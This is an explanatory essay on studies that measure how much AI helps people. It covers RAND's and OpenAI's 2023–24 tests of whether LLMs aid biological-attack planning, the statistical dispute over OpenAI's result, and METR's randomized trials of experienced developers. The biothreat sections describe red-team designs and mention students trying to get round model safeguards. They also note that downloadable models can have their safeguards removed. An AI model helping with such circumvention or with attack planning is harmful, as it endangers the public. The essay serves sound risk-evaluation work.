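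The exercise could not show whether AI saves time, since every team had the same seven weeks. One team said that LLM A "just saves time", and saving time might matter a great deal to a real attacker. The exercise also did not test whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the ability of the LLMs then available, which is a stronger claim than a null result. They based it partly on the chat logs, where they found no information that gave the AI teams a meaningful advantage. The AI teams' low scores are weaker evidence, because the teams without AI also scored low. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or that the design of the exercise may have held them back. Either problem could have produced a null result even if the models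 were dangerous.

A third explanation is that such attacks are very difficult. Mouton and colleagues cite a database covering 50 years of terrorism, in which only 36 of 209,706 attacks, or about one in 5,800, used a biological weapon. The median number of deaths in those 36 attacks was zero. Mouton and colleagues also say that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

### The people mattered more than the AI

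RAND added three extra teams to the third scenario, all with access to an LLM. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 teams. The other team had a lot of experience with LLMs but no background in biology or operations. It received the highest score, 5.24.

The best and worst of these teams scored 4 points apart, about 18 times the average difference between the main teams with and without AI. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team probably mattered more than whether it had an LLM. The exercise also had little statistical power because 12 teams are too few to average out the differences between people.

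The winning team's result is weaker evidence than it first appears that expert users can get much more out of a model. Mouton and colleagues read the team's chat logs, talked to its members, and found that its success in biology came mainly from careful reading of published research. The team also started late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar reduction, its plan would have come second.

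The low scores of the two inexperienced teams are even harder to interpret. They suggest that an LLM in 2023 could not replace knowledge of biology, but RAND had no similar team without an LLM, and such a team might have done even worse. The exercise therefore gives no estimate of novice uplift, the effect that most worried Soice and colleagues.

The models' safeguards also limited what the exercise could show. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it said they had fallen back on ordinary searches. LLM B answered more readily, but its answers needed checking, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. Another team was pleased with LLM B and said it had given them the information they needed, but their plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12. As with the Boston consultants who chose the wrong brand on GPT-4's advice, users' satisfaction did not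 necessarily mean they were doing well.

RAND therefore tested LLMs together with their safeguards. If a model could have helped but refused, the exercise counted that as no uplift. This is reasonable for a product that people can use only through its developer. The results are much weaker evidence about models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and RAND did not test any models without them.

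### OpenAI's 100 participants

On January 31, 2024, six days after RAND announced its results, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study with more participants and much shorter tasks than RAND's. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet.

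The biologists who had AI used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI considered this version too sensitive to give to the students, who received the standard one. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools.

Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and all but two finished in time. They completed five tasks written by Gryphon Scientific, one for each stage of making a biological threat. OpenAI used a different biological agent for each task so that nobody would learn a complete process. The tasks had model answers, unlike RAND's open-ended plans. Graders used these answers to score accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10, without knowing which participants had access to AI. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

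Average scores rose slightly with AI:

| Gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. Participants with AI were no faster than those without it, and they rated the tasks about as difficult. Some of the gain in completeness may only reflect GPT-4's tendency to produce long answers. OpenAI points out that people searching the web do not always write down every relevant detail they find.

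The biologists gained over three times as much accuracy as the students, but the two groups used different models, so the study can't show that AI helps experts more than beginners. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations, compared with about 1% of the biologists', and OpenAI observed that students spent considerable time trying to get round the safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25.

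To judge whether the gains mattered in practice, OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. On almost every task, more people reached this score with AI than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI said it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. A score of 8 also has no known relationship to an attacker's chance of success.

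The scoring may not have measured expertise very well. A commenter on *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that biologists with only the internet did not do notably better than students with only the internet. If a doctorate and years of laboratory work barely raise someone's score, a small gain from AI is weak evidence about whether AI can stand in for an expert. The two groups may have scored similarly for other reasons, such as the tasks requiring very specialised knowledge, or skill at searching mattering more than training in biology.

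OpenAI suggested several reasons why its conclusions differed from RAND's, including its larger sample, its shorter tasks and its use of a model that did not refuse requests. The two results do not clearly conflict, because RAND's interval includes modest gains and the experiments used different scales and kinds of participants.

### Did a statistical correction hide a real effect?

The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms when a study runs many significance tests, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. It divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, such as one per task for the biologists and one per task for the students, the threshold for each test would be 0.5%.

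OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the result would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and made no correction. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that this was the right analysis. He said the correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated ideas and report whichever one happens to work, and that OpenAI had one obvious question from the beginning, whether an LLM makes people more accurate. He thought the correction was probably an honest mistake, but said it had led OpenAI to underreport the risk.

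Marcus is right about the main point. Total accuracy is a natural measure of what OpenAI wanted to know, and treating each task as a separate question wastes much of the information in a small study. The correction is also stricter than necessary because the same people did all five tasks, which makes the results related. OpenAI used this method even though it makes missed effects more likely, and OpenAI had written that missing a real effect in tests of dangerous abilities could be much worse than raising a false alarm.

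Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Marcus quotes a colleague who noted that people with AI did better in nine of the ten comparisons, and adds that on each of the five tasks, more biologists with AI than without it reached the 8-point threshold. Marcus treats the second pattern as significant by itself because five coin tosses have only a 1 in 32 chance of all coming up heads. Unlike coin tosses, though, the task results were not independent. If the 25 biologists with AI happened to be slightly more capable than the other 25, they would tend to lead on every task.

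Marcus also pointed out that four of 25 biologists with AI reached the threshold on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. The risk ratio is 4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 33. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to AI would occur about 17% of the time. This task was also picked from five as a striking example after the results were known, and corrections for multiple tests are meant to guard against that kind of selection.

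Even the uncorrected result for total accuracy calls for some caution. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement and so reach significance more easily than the usual two-sided tests. It also reported five measures without naming a primary outcome. The result would be much harder to dispute if OpenAI had publicly committed to total accuracy before the study began. The data are moderate evidence of a small real gain for biologists using a model without refusals, but they provide little evidence either way about students.

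### How people received the results

Readers often took both studies as more reassuring than they were. A LessWrong editor retitled a post about the RAND exercise because the original title attributed a belief to RAND as a whole. The new title, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, could still suggest that RAND had shown the effect to be zero. Commenters welcomed a large, well-designed study but pointed out that it had tested models with safeguards. One hoped AI companies would have RAND repeat it on each new model before release.

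The LessWrong post about OpenAI's study first presented it as a second finding of no effect, although average accuracy had risen in both groups. Its author added a note about Marcus's criticism after a reader mentioned it. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the additional risk "negligible". The news site Semafor reported the small increase in its headline, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, and quoted the technology site Gizmodo, which suspected that OpenAI wanted to calm policymakers.

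In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that March, Matthew Walsh (2024) argued that neither study was conclusive and that both organisations might have overstated their findings. RAND had announced that LLMs did not increase the risk of an attack, although it had tested only planning. OpenAI had tested only whether people could find information, but had written about creating biological threats. Walsh also criticised OpenAI's scoring because someone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, and so could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

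Walsh wanted researchers to examine why plans failed as well as how they scored, and to name the models they tested. He also said that people may distrust a company that tests its own product, but that an outside organisation may be unable to get a model without safeguards, such as the one OpenAI gave its biologists.

Both studies tested models from 2023 and are not evidence about 2026 systems. Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far the 2023 models were from being useful to an attacker, so their result could not show how quickly later models might become useful.

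OpenAI's researchers also found that dangerous information was already easier to find online than they had expected, yet biological attacks remained rare. This observation depends less on the model than their others do. They thought attackers were more likely held back by a lack of laboratory access and skills. Neither study tested whether AI could help people overcome either obstacle.

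## METR's 2025 trial of experienced software developers

GitHub's Copilot experiment found a large productivity gain when programmers wrote a small web server, but few professionals spend their days on that kind of work. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, studied experienced developers working on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had saved them time, but their tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

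*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR's interest went beyond ordinary office productivity to whether AI tools speed up AI research, which it called a top priority to track in a progress report covering summer 2025 (METR, 2025). Concern about that speed-up also lay behind Open Philanthropy's interest in measuring capabilities. Becker and colleagues thank Cotra and Merali for feedback on the design or drafts.

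### Why METR used real work and randomized tasks

Becker and colleagues compared their trial with six earlier studies of coding assistants, all of which had found gains, ranging from 21% to 65% on various measures. Three of the six, including GitHub's, gave programmers a set exercise. GitHub's was to write a simple web server. An LLM's training data probably includes many similar servers, which gives it an advantage it would lack on less familiar work.

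The other three studies followed programmers at their normal work but counted their output, such as lines of code or proposed changes. These counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or a programmer may split one change into several. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI, then measuring how long the task took.

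METR also wanted people who knew their projects well. Earlier studies had tended to find that AI helped less experienced workers most, as it did with the Boston consultants, and there was less research on experts. Becker (2025) gave another reason in a talk later that year, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*. METR's benchmarks compare AI with skilled professionals who are new to the task, a bit like engineers in their first week at a job. Someone who has maintained a project for years may be much faster, leaving less for AI to improve. Benchmarks also commonly stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, a problem that field experiments avoid.

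METR randomized tasks rather than developers, so each of its 16 developers worked both with and without AI, and differences between people largely cancelled out. If METR had instead given AI to only half of the developers, the result would have depended heavily on which group the fastest people landed in. METR (2026), in a report on its follow-up trial, confirms that randomizing developers would have less statistical power. However, randomizing tasks makes the result sensitive to which tasks developers submit, because they can leave out any they dread doing without AI.

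### How the trial worked

METR recruited developers through its own contacts, online forums and messages to contributors to popular open-source projects. Fifty-one developers filled in a preliminary survey, and 16 ended up in the results. METR excluded three others, two because their projects had paused indefinitely and one because of widespread cheating.

The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 changes to the code. The projects averaged over 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. They included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell.

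Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which programmers call "issues". METR asked developers to split tasks into pieces of two hours or less where they could. One of the researchers explained, in a reply to Yadav's post about the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, that developers still expected a good number to take longer. Developers estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. After they had given both estimates, METR flipped a simulated coin to decide whether they could use AI for that task.

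When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools or none. When it was disallowed, they could not use chatbots, coding agents or AI autocomplete, but they could still use ordinary search engines. They did their tasks in any order, usually recording their screens, and submitted the finished code to their project's normal review. They logged the time they actively spent working before the review and on any corrections afterwards. METR paid them $150 an hour.

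METR gave the developers subscriptions to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files, run commands and correct its own mistakes. It also taught them the basics in a 30-minute call. The developers mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time. Before the trial, 93% had used LLMs, but only 44% had used Cursor.

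The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. METR closely analysed 44 screen recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, and in about one in six of them the developer never prompted an AI model. If permission made no difference to those tasks, the slowdown on the others was somewhat larger than the average.

### Turning hours into a percentage

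The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed. The tasks took two hours on average, but some took minutes and others most of a day. With such a wide range, a few very long tasks could dominate a comparison of ordinary averages. Becker and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithm of the time, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes. Their regression was

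log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. "AI" equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The number α sets the baseline, δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε covers everything else that affects how long a task takes. The key number is β, the effect of AI on the logarithm of the time. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1.

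In an invented example, two pairs of tasks each contain one task done without AI and one done with it, both with the same forecast. The first pair took 60 minutes without AI and 90 with it, and the second took 200 without AI and 190 with it. The differences in logarithms are log(90/60) ≈ 0.405 and log(190/200) ≈ −0.051, which average 0.177. Since e^0.177 − 1 ≈ 0.19, the tasks took 19% longer with AI on average. Comparing total minutes instead would give an increase of only about 8%, because the longer pair would count for more.

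METR's actual result was also +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. These figures imply that β was about 0.175, with a standard error of about 0.079. The interval for β is 0.175 ± 1.96 × 0.079, or 0.020 to 0.330, which converts to 2% to 39%. The result is only just statistically significant.

Adjusting for the developers' forecasts lowers the estimated slowdown considerably. On simple averages, tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed, but by chance those tasks were a little harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the tasks where AI was disallowed. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of those forecasts gives an increase of about 22%, close to the regression's 19%. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced the forecasts.

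### What people expected

METR asked the developers for their overall impression at the end of the trial. It also gave 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts details of the design and the projects, asked them to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate predictions.

| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
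| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the experts expected it to take about 61 or 62 minutes with AI, and the developers expected 76. After the trial, the developers believed it would have taken 80 minutes. Based on the measured effect, it would have taken 119 minutes.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take a long time, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times both with AI and without it. They also had some sense of which tasks suited AI, and were not slowed down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. But they overestimated how much AI would help overall, and their estimates barely changed after weeks of using it.

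In an essay about how it communicates research, METR (2025) says it considered the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured more robust than the slowdown itself. The statistics support that view, since the confidence interval comes close to zero but remains far from a 20% time saving. METR also expected the gap to appear in more settings than the slowdown would, and considered a chart title that said developers overestimate their speedup.

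METR decided to put the slowdown in the title anyway. Many of its researchers thought AI was advancing quickly, and METR worried that if they were wrong, playing down a conflicting result would mislead people. The result was also in some tension with METR's own finding that AI systems could complete software tasks that take people one to two hours. METR added the developers' experience and the size of their projects to the chart so that people who saw only the chart would be less likely to overgeneralize.

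### Why AI might have slowed them down

The slowdown is odd because developers who were allowed to use AI could have ignored it. Becker at first suspected a problem with the experiment. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations using interviews, surveys, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. The trial was too small to test each explanation properly, so these findings are suggestive at best.

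Overoptimism is one of the five factors, and it helps explain why developers kept using AI. People who believe a tool is saving them time have little reason to stop using it. Another participant described being tempted to keep pressing a button that has a small chance of solving the whole problem, because the alternative is tedious work.

The other four likely explanations concern how well the AI suited the work. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as familiar. The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that the AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line was needed for compatibility with older software. Finally, its work was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every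 line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

Low reliability hurts experts more than newcomers, as a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose that asking an AI for a solution and checking it takes 20 minutes. If the solution is usable, tidying it takes another 10. If not, the developer starts again by hand. A newcomer who needs 60 minutes to do the job by hand will spend 30 minutes when the AI succeeds and 80 when it fails. If it succeeds half the time, the newcomer averages 55 minutes, saving 5. An expert who needs only 30 minutes by hand will spend 30 minutes when the AI succeeds and 50 when it fails, averaging 40. The expert takes a third longer with the AI than by hand, and would break even only if the AI never failed.

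The recordings give a rough picture of how developers spent their time. METR paid people to label what developers were doing in 143 hours of video, about 29% of all the time they worked, and kept 84 hours for this analysis. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work and 4% waiting for it, or about 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more. One participant said that before the trial they had often opened social media while a prompt ran and stayed there much longer than the AI needed, but that they were more conscientious during the trial.

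Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A participant who maintains jsdom, a project that recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript, found that AI made repetitive work more fun but doubted that AI made it faster. If developers judge their productivity partly by how tired they feel, this could help explain why they misjudged AI's effect, though METR's evidence on this was mixed.

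AI may also have slowed developers by encouraging them to do more on each task. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and more code does not necessarily mean more functionality. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed less than those who said it hadn't, the opposite of what would be expected if the extra work had caused the slowdown.

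### Could the measurement be wrong?

Becker and colleagues found little sign that measurement errors produced the slowdown. Developers reported their own hours. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by video length and 24% by self-report. Among developers who used similar editors with and without AI, the slowdown was 24%, so an unfamiliar editor probably did not cause it. The researchers found forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 recordings.

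About 12% of tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the trial, so METR had to estimate how long corrections to them would take. It recalculated the slowdown with an extra hour for every unreviewed task in one group and none in the other, a much larger gap than that between the average correction times of 15 minutes with AI and 9 minutes without it. The slowdown was still 14% when the hour was added to tasks done without AI, and 23% when it was added to tasks done with AI.

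Unfinished tasks could have made AI look worse than it was. If developers abandoned hard tasks when they could not use AI, the remaining tasks in that condition would be easier. Developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard. They said these decisions had nothing to do with whether AI was allowed, and METR agreed after reviewing the tasks. They also failed to finish 13 others, split almost evenly between the two conditions. Among developers who completed every task they had committed to, AI slowed work by 21%, so unfinished tasks do not seem to explain much of the slowdown.

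Some critics thought that hourly pay encouraged people to work slowly. This would explain the result only if it slowed work with AI more than work without it. That is possible, since an hourly worker loses no pay by letting an AI run for a few more minutes, but Becker saw nothing in the recordings to suggest it. METR had avoided paying per task because developers might then have done careless work or split their work into smaller pieces. One participant, whose employer received the money, said they had too much other work to go slowly on purpose.

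### Few developers

The sample was small, at sixteen people, and their results varied widely. About a quarter were faster with AI, including one who saved an estimated 38% of the time. Each developer completed between 2 and 28 tasks, so most of the individual estimates are mostly noise. The interval for one participant's estimate ran from taking three times as long with AI to saving 40% of the time.

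The maintainer of jsdom wondered whether they had been unlucky. One AI-allowed task took over four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes, while a bug fix without AI took 6 minutes instead of 20. But they concluded that the average over all the tasks was more trustworthy than guesses about individual ones.

The data from 246 tasks make it fairly likely that AI slowed these 16 developers, but it is less certain whether similar developers would also be slower. Becker and colleagues mostly hold the group of developers fixed and estimate how much the result might change with different tasks and random assignments. When they also allowed for a different selection of developers, by repeatedly resampling both developers and tasks, the confidence interval widened somewhat. This matters because the original interval only narrowly excluded zero. Becker said that a small study should change people's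 views only modestly.

### Experience with Cursor

In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2025) offered a popular explanation for the result. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before, so Willison suspected that the trial mainly measured the time people lose while learning to use AI. The only developer reported to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was faster with AI.

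Nate Rush, a leader of the trial, replied that people in some earlier trials had no more experience with their tools but still worked faster. Before METR had a result, reviewers who worried about experience were mostly concerned about prompting, and nearly all of the developers had done plenty of that. Rush also pointed out that heavy users of AI might get worse at working without it. They would appear to gain more from AI even if they were no faster with it than anyone else. But Rush agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial could not test this.

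A statistician who advised METR wrote in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves as average or better at using Cursor by the end of the trial. The forecasters predicted a large speedup even though METR had told them that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor before, which was lower than the true figure.

The paper's data show no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks hardly changed the result. The apparent advantage of long experience also weakened after publication, when a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and including them reduces the estimated speedup for the most experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are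 too few to settle the question, but the correction removes most of the best evidence for Willison's explanation.

A better version of the argument is that the trial could have missed gains that appear only after developers prepare a project for AI. Another commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter pointed out that using AI well partly means doing this preparation, for example by writing down the project's conventions where the AI will read them. Developers had little reason to do so while METR was timing individual tasks. The maintainer of jsdom decided that it was not worthwhile for nine AI-allowed tasks, but thought it might be for someone who used AI every day.

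### Unusual projects and selected tasks

Critics also objected that large, mature projects run by experts are a poor setting for AI. METR largely agrees, and two of its five likely explanations for the slowdown are that the developers knew their projects well and that the projects were large and complex. Becker believes AI helped with their own work on smaller projects. This limits how far the slowdown applies elsewhere, but it does not excuse the experts' inaccurate forecasts, because they knew what kinds of projects and developers METR was studying.

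The choice of tasks is harder to assess. Developers said the tasks were typical of their work but on the small side, and the trial left out activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. A participant who worked on the software behind LessWrong withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended projects, where they thought AI might have helped more. If others did the same, the trial would underestimate how much AI helps with their work as a whole.

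People who relied heavily on AI may also have been reluctant to join, since they would have to give it up for half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that it would probably keep them from taking part again. Both selection effects became much more serious in METR's second trial.

### Limits of the result

Becker and colleagues wrote that their evidence does not show that AI slows down most developers, or that it fails to help people in other kinds of work. They considered it quite possible that AI would speed up programmers starting a new project or working with unfamiliar code. They also thought better ways of using the existing models might help even the developers in the trial. For example, Cursor normally had a model generate only a small amount of text for each request, whereas a more expensive system could produce many solutions and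 pick the best.

METR also had early evidence that AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from several of these projects without human help. The agents usually left out project requirements such as documentation or important tests. These omissions help explain how AI could slow developers down yet score well on benchmarks. Automatic tests may pass code that a project's maintainers would reject, and someone then has to finish it, which takes time.

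The developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was still an early preview, and the developer who maintains jsdom worked with one agent at a time. That developer later thought running several in parallel would be a better way to save time, because a slow or stuck agent would not hold up its user. The participant from LessWrong could believe that AI had slowed them down in February, but found it much harder to believe that the models available by July would do so. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, although its second trial could not reliably measure how much.

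## Why METR's second developer trial gave no reliable estimate

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out how newer AI tools affected developers. As before, developers described each task first, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it. The 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Their median experience was ten years. The new recruits came from a more varied set of projects, some smaller and less mature. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

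| Trial and group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the new results is statistically significant. The evidence for a change between the trials is somewhat stronger. If the returning developers' result and the first trial's are treated as independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. However, six of the original developers did not return, and those who did may have been unusual.

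The new developers gained less than the returning ones, the opposite of what we would expect if large, mature projects had contributed to the original slowdown. Chance could easily explain the difference. When METR published the figures in February 2026, it warned that they were a poor measure of AI's real effect on these developers, mainly because of which developers and tasks had been left out.

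### Missing developers and missing tasks

More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. The trial therefore tended to leave out the people who expected the most from AI. METR thinks these higher expectations were the main cause of this reluctance, but that the lower pay probably contributed.

Those who did join could still keep tasks out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, saying, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." At least one participant in the first trial had also withheld tasks, but the practice seemed more common in the second.

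In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes by hand. With AI, eight would take 57 minutes and two would take 15. All ten would take 600 minutes by hand and 8 × 57 + 2 × 15 = 486 minutes with AI, a saving of 19%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the remaining eight take 480 minutes by hand and 456 with AI, so the measured saving falls to 5%. With METR's method of averaging logarithms, the saving falls from 27% to 5%.

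Random assignment cannot correct for this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. The trial would correctly measure the effect on the eight submitted tasks, but not on the other two. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. If they gave up on the hardest tasks, the results understated how much AI helped. METR had found little sign of this bias in the first trial.

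Coding agents made working time hard to record. Someone who spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, then does unrelated work for 40 minutes while it runs, could reasonably log either 5 minutes or 45. Time was even harder to record for developers who ran several agents at once. Some participants also said the finished code differed in quality between the two conditions, or that they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests, so the recorded times did not always cover comparable work. METR considered the unfinished tasks, the time records and the differences in quality less serious than the missing people and tasks.

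### How far off is the estimate?

METR believes the raw figures probably understate how much time AI saved these developers. It adds that the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) went a little further, saying the new data suggested "material acceleration" from recent models. That judgement is based partly on conversations with participants, since both confidence intervals include zero.

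The argument for a hidden speedup assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. Developers in the first trial badly overestimated AI's benefit, but people can be far too optimistic overall and still know which of two tasks suits AI better. If developers do know this, withholding the tasks that suit AI better will bias the result.

The blogger TFD (2026) analysed METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and estimated that AI reduced completion time by 6% across the whole sample and by 25% for the developer who gained most. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The predictions therefore seem to contain some information, though TFD gave no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger gap.

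TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the estimated overall saving to about 20%. These assumptions favoured a large effect, and TFD did not present the figure as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because developers said they had kept back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI instead of 20. Such a task saves 90% of the time, far more than the average for any developer in the data.

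### Six alternatives

METR listed six other ways to study the question. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, so that more people would agree to work without AI and follow the rules. These experiments would cost more per hour and include few projects lasting several days, where agents might save the most time.

METR could also give everyone the same fixed task. Developers could then no longer withhold the tasks that suited AI best, but the result might depend heavily on which task the researchers chose. GitHub's Copilot experiment, in which developers wrote a web server, had this problem. A third option is to randomize developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That removes much of the reason to withhold particular tasks. But it would lower the trial's statistical power and make AI enthusiasts even less willing to take part,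 since they might have to work without AI for the whole trial.

The remaining three options don't require anyone to give up AI. METR can keep testing agents working alone, but an agent that scores well may still leave work for a person to do. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes*, a list of its less polished research, that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. Observational data from ordinary use are plentiful, but people mostly use AI where they expect it to work. Questionnaires are cheap and can reach people inside AI companies, but respondents have to estimate correctly how long their work would have taken without AI.

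METR's list of notes, which runs to November 16, 2026, includes no new randomized trial of developers, but METR publishes its main research separately. Meanwhile, METR has tried using observational data and questionnaires.

### Transcripts and a survey

Seven METR employees supplied 5,305 transcripts of their work with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. METR (2026) had an LLM estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output, then divided that estimate by the time the employee spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the employee.

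METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In a check against 34 human estimates, its LLM judge usually gave longer times than people. The transcripts also leave out meetings and other work done without Claude Code. If someone codes with AI for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends four hours in meetings, the day's output would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used similar LLM estimates to study engineers working on OpenAI's Codex, and also considers its result an upper bound.

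The employee with the largest time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. METR's trials had developers complete one task at a time, so the trials may have missed gains from running agents in parallel. But with seven people, it is hard to separate the effect of parallel agents from other differences between that employee and the rest.

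Another difficulty is that AI changes which tasks people choose. Employees sometimes used Claude Code to make things they would never have bothered to build by hand. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) describes a hypothetical engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours making code changes, with each document or change taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, the engineer finishes four documents and eight code changes instead of four of each.

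The old workload would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 8/6 − 1 ≈ 33%. The new workload takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, a gain of 50%. Suppose the value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes), so that each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of about 41%. If the developer instead starts with five hours on each kind of work and AI makes code changes five times as fast, the three gains differ more, at 67%, 200% and 124%.

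Developers in METR's trials probably submitted a mixture of old and new kinds of tasks, so the results match neither the gain on old work nor the gain on new work. Withholding tasks lowers the estimate of time saved, but some of the withheld tasks may be worth much less than the hours they would take by hand, so the second trial may not simply understate AI's benefit.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked them directly how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answers to three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The median estimate of the increase in speed was higher, at 3 times. On one of the value questions, respondents put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

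The rising trend is plausible, but the levels are less reliable. Only about 2% of people replied to METR's emails, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

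### Evidence without random assignment

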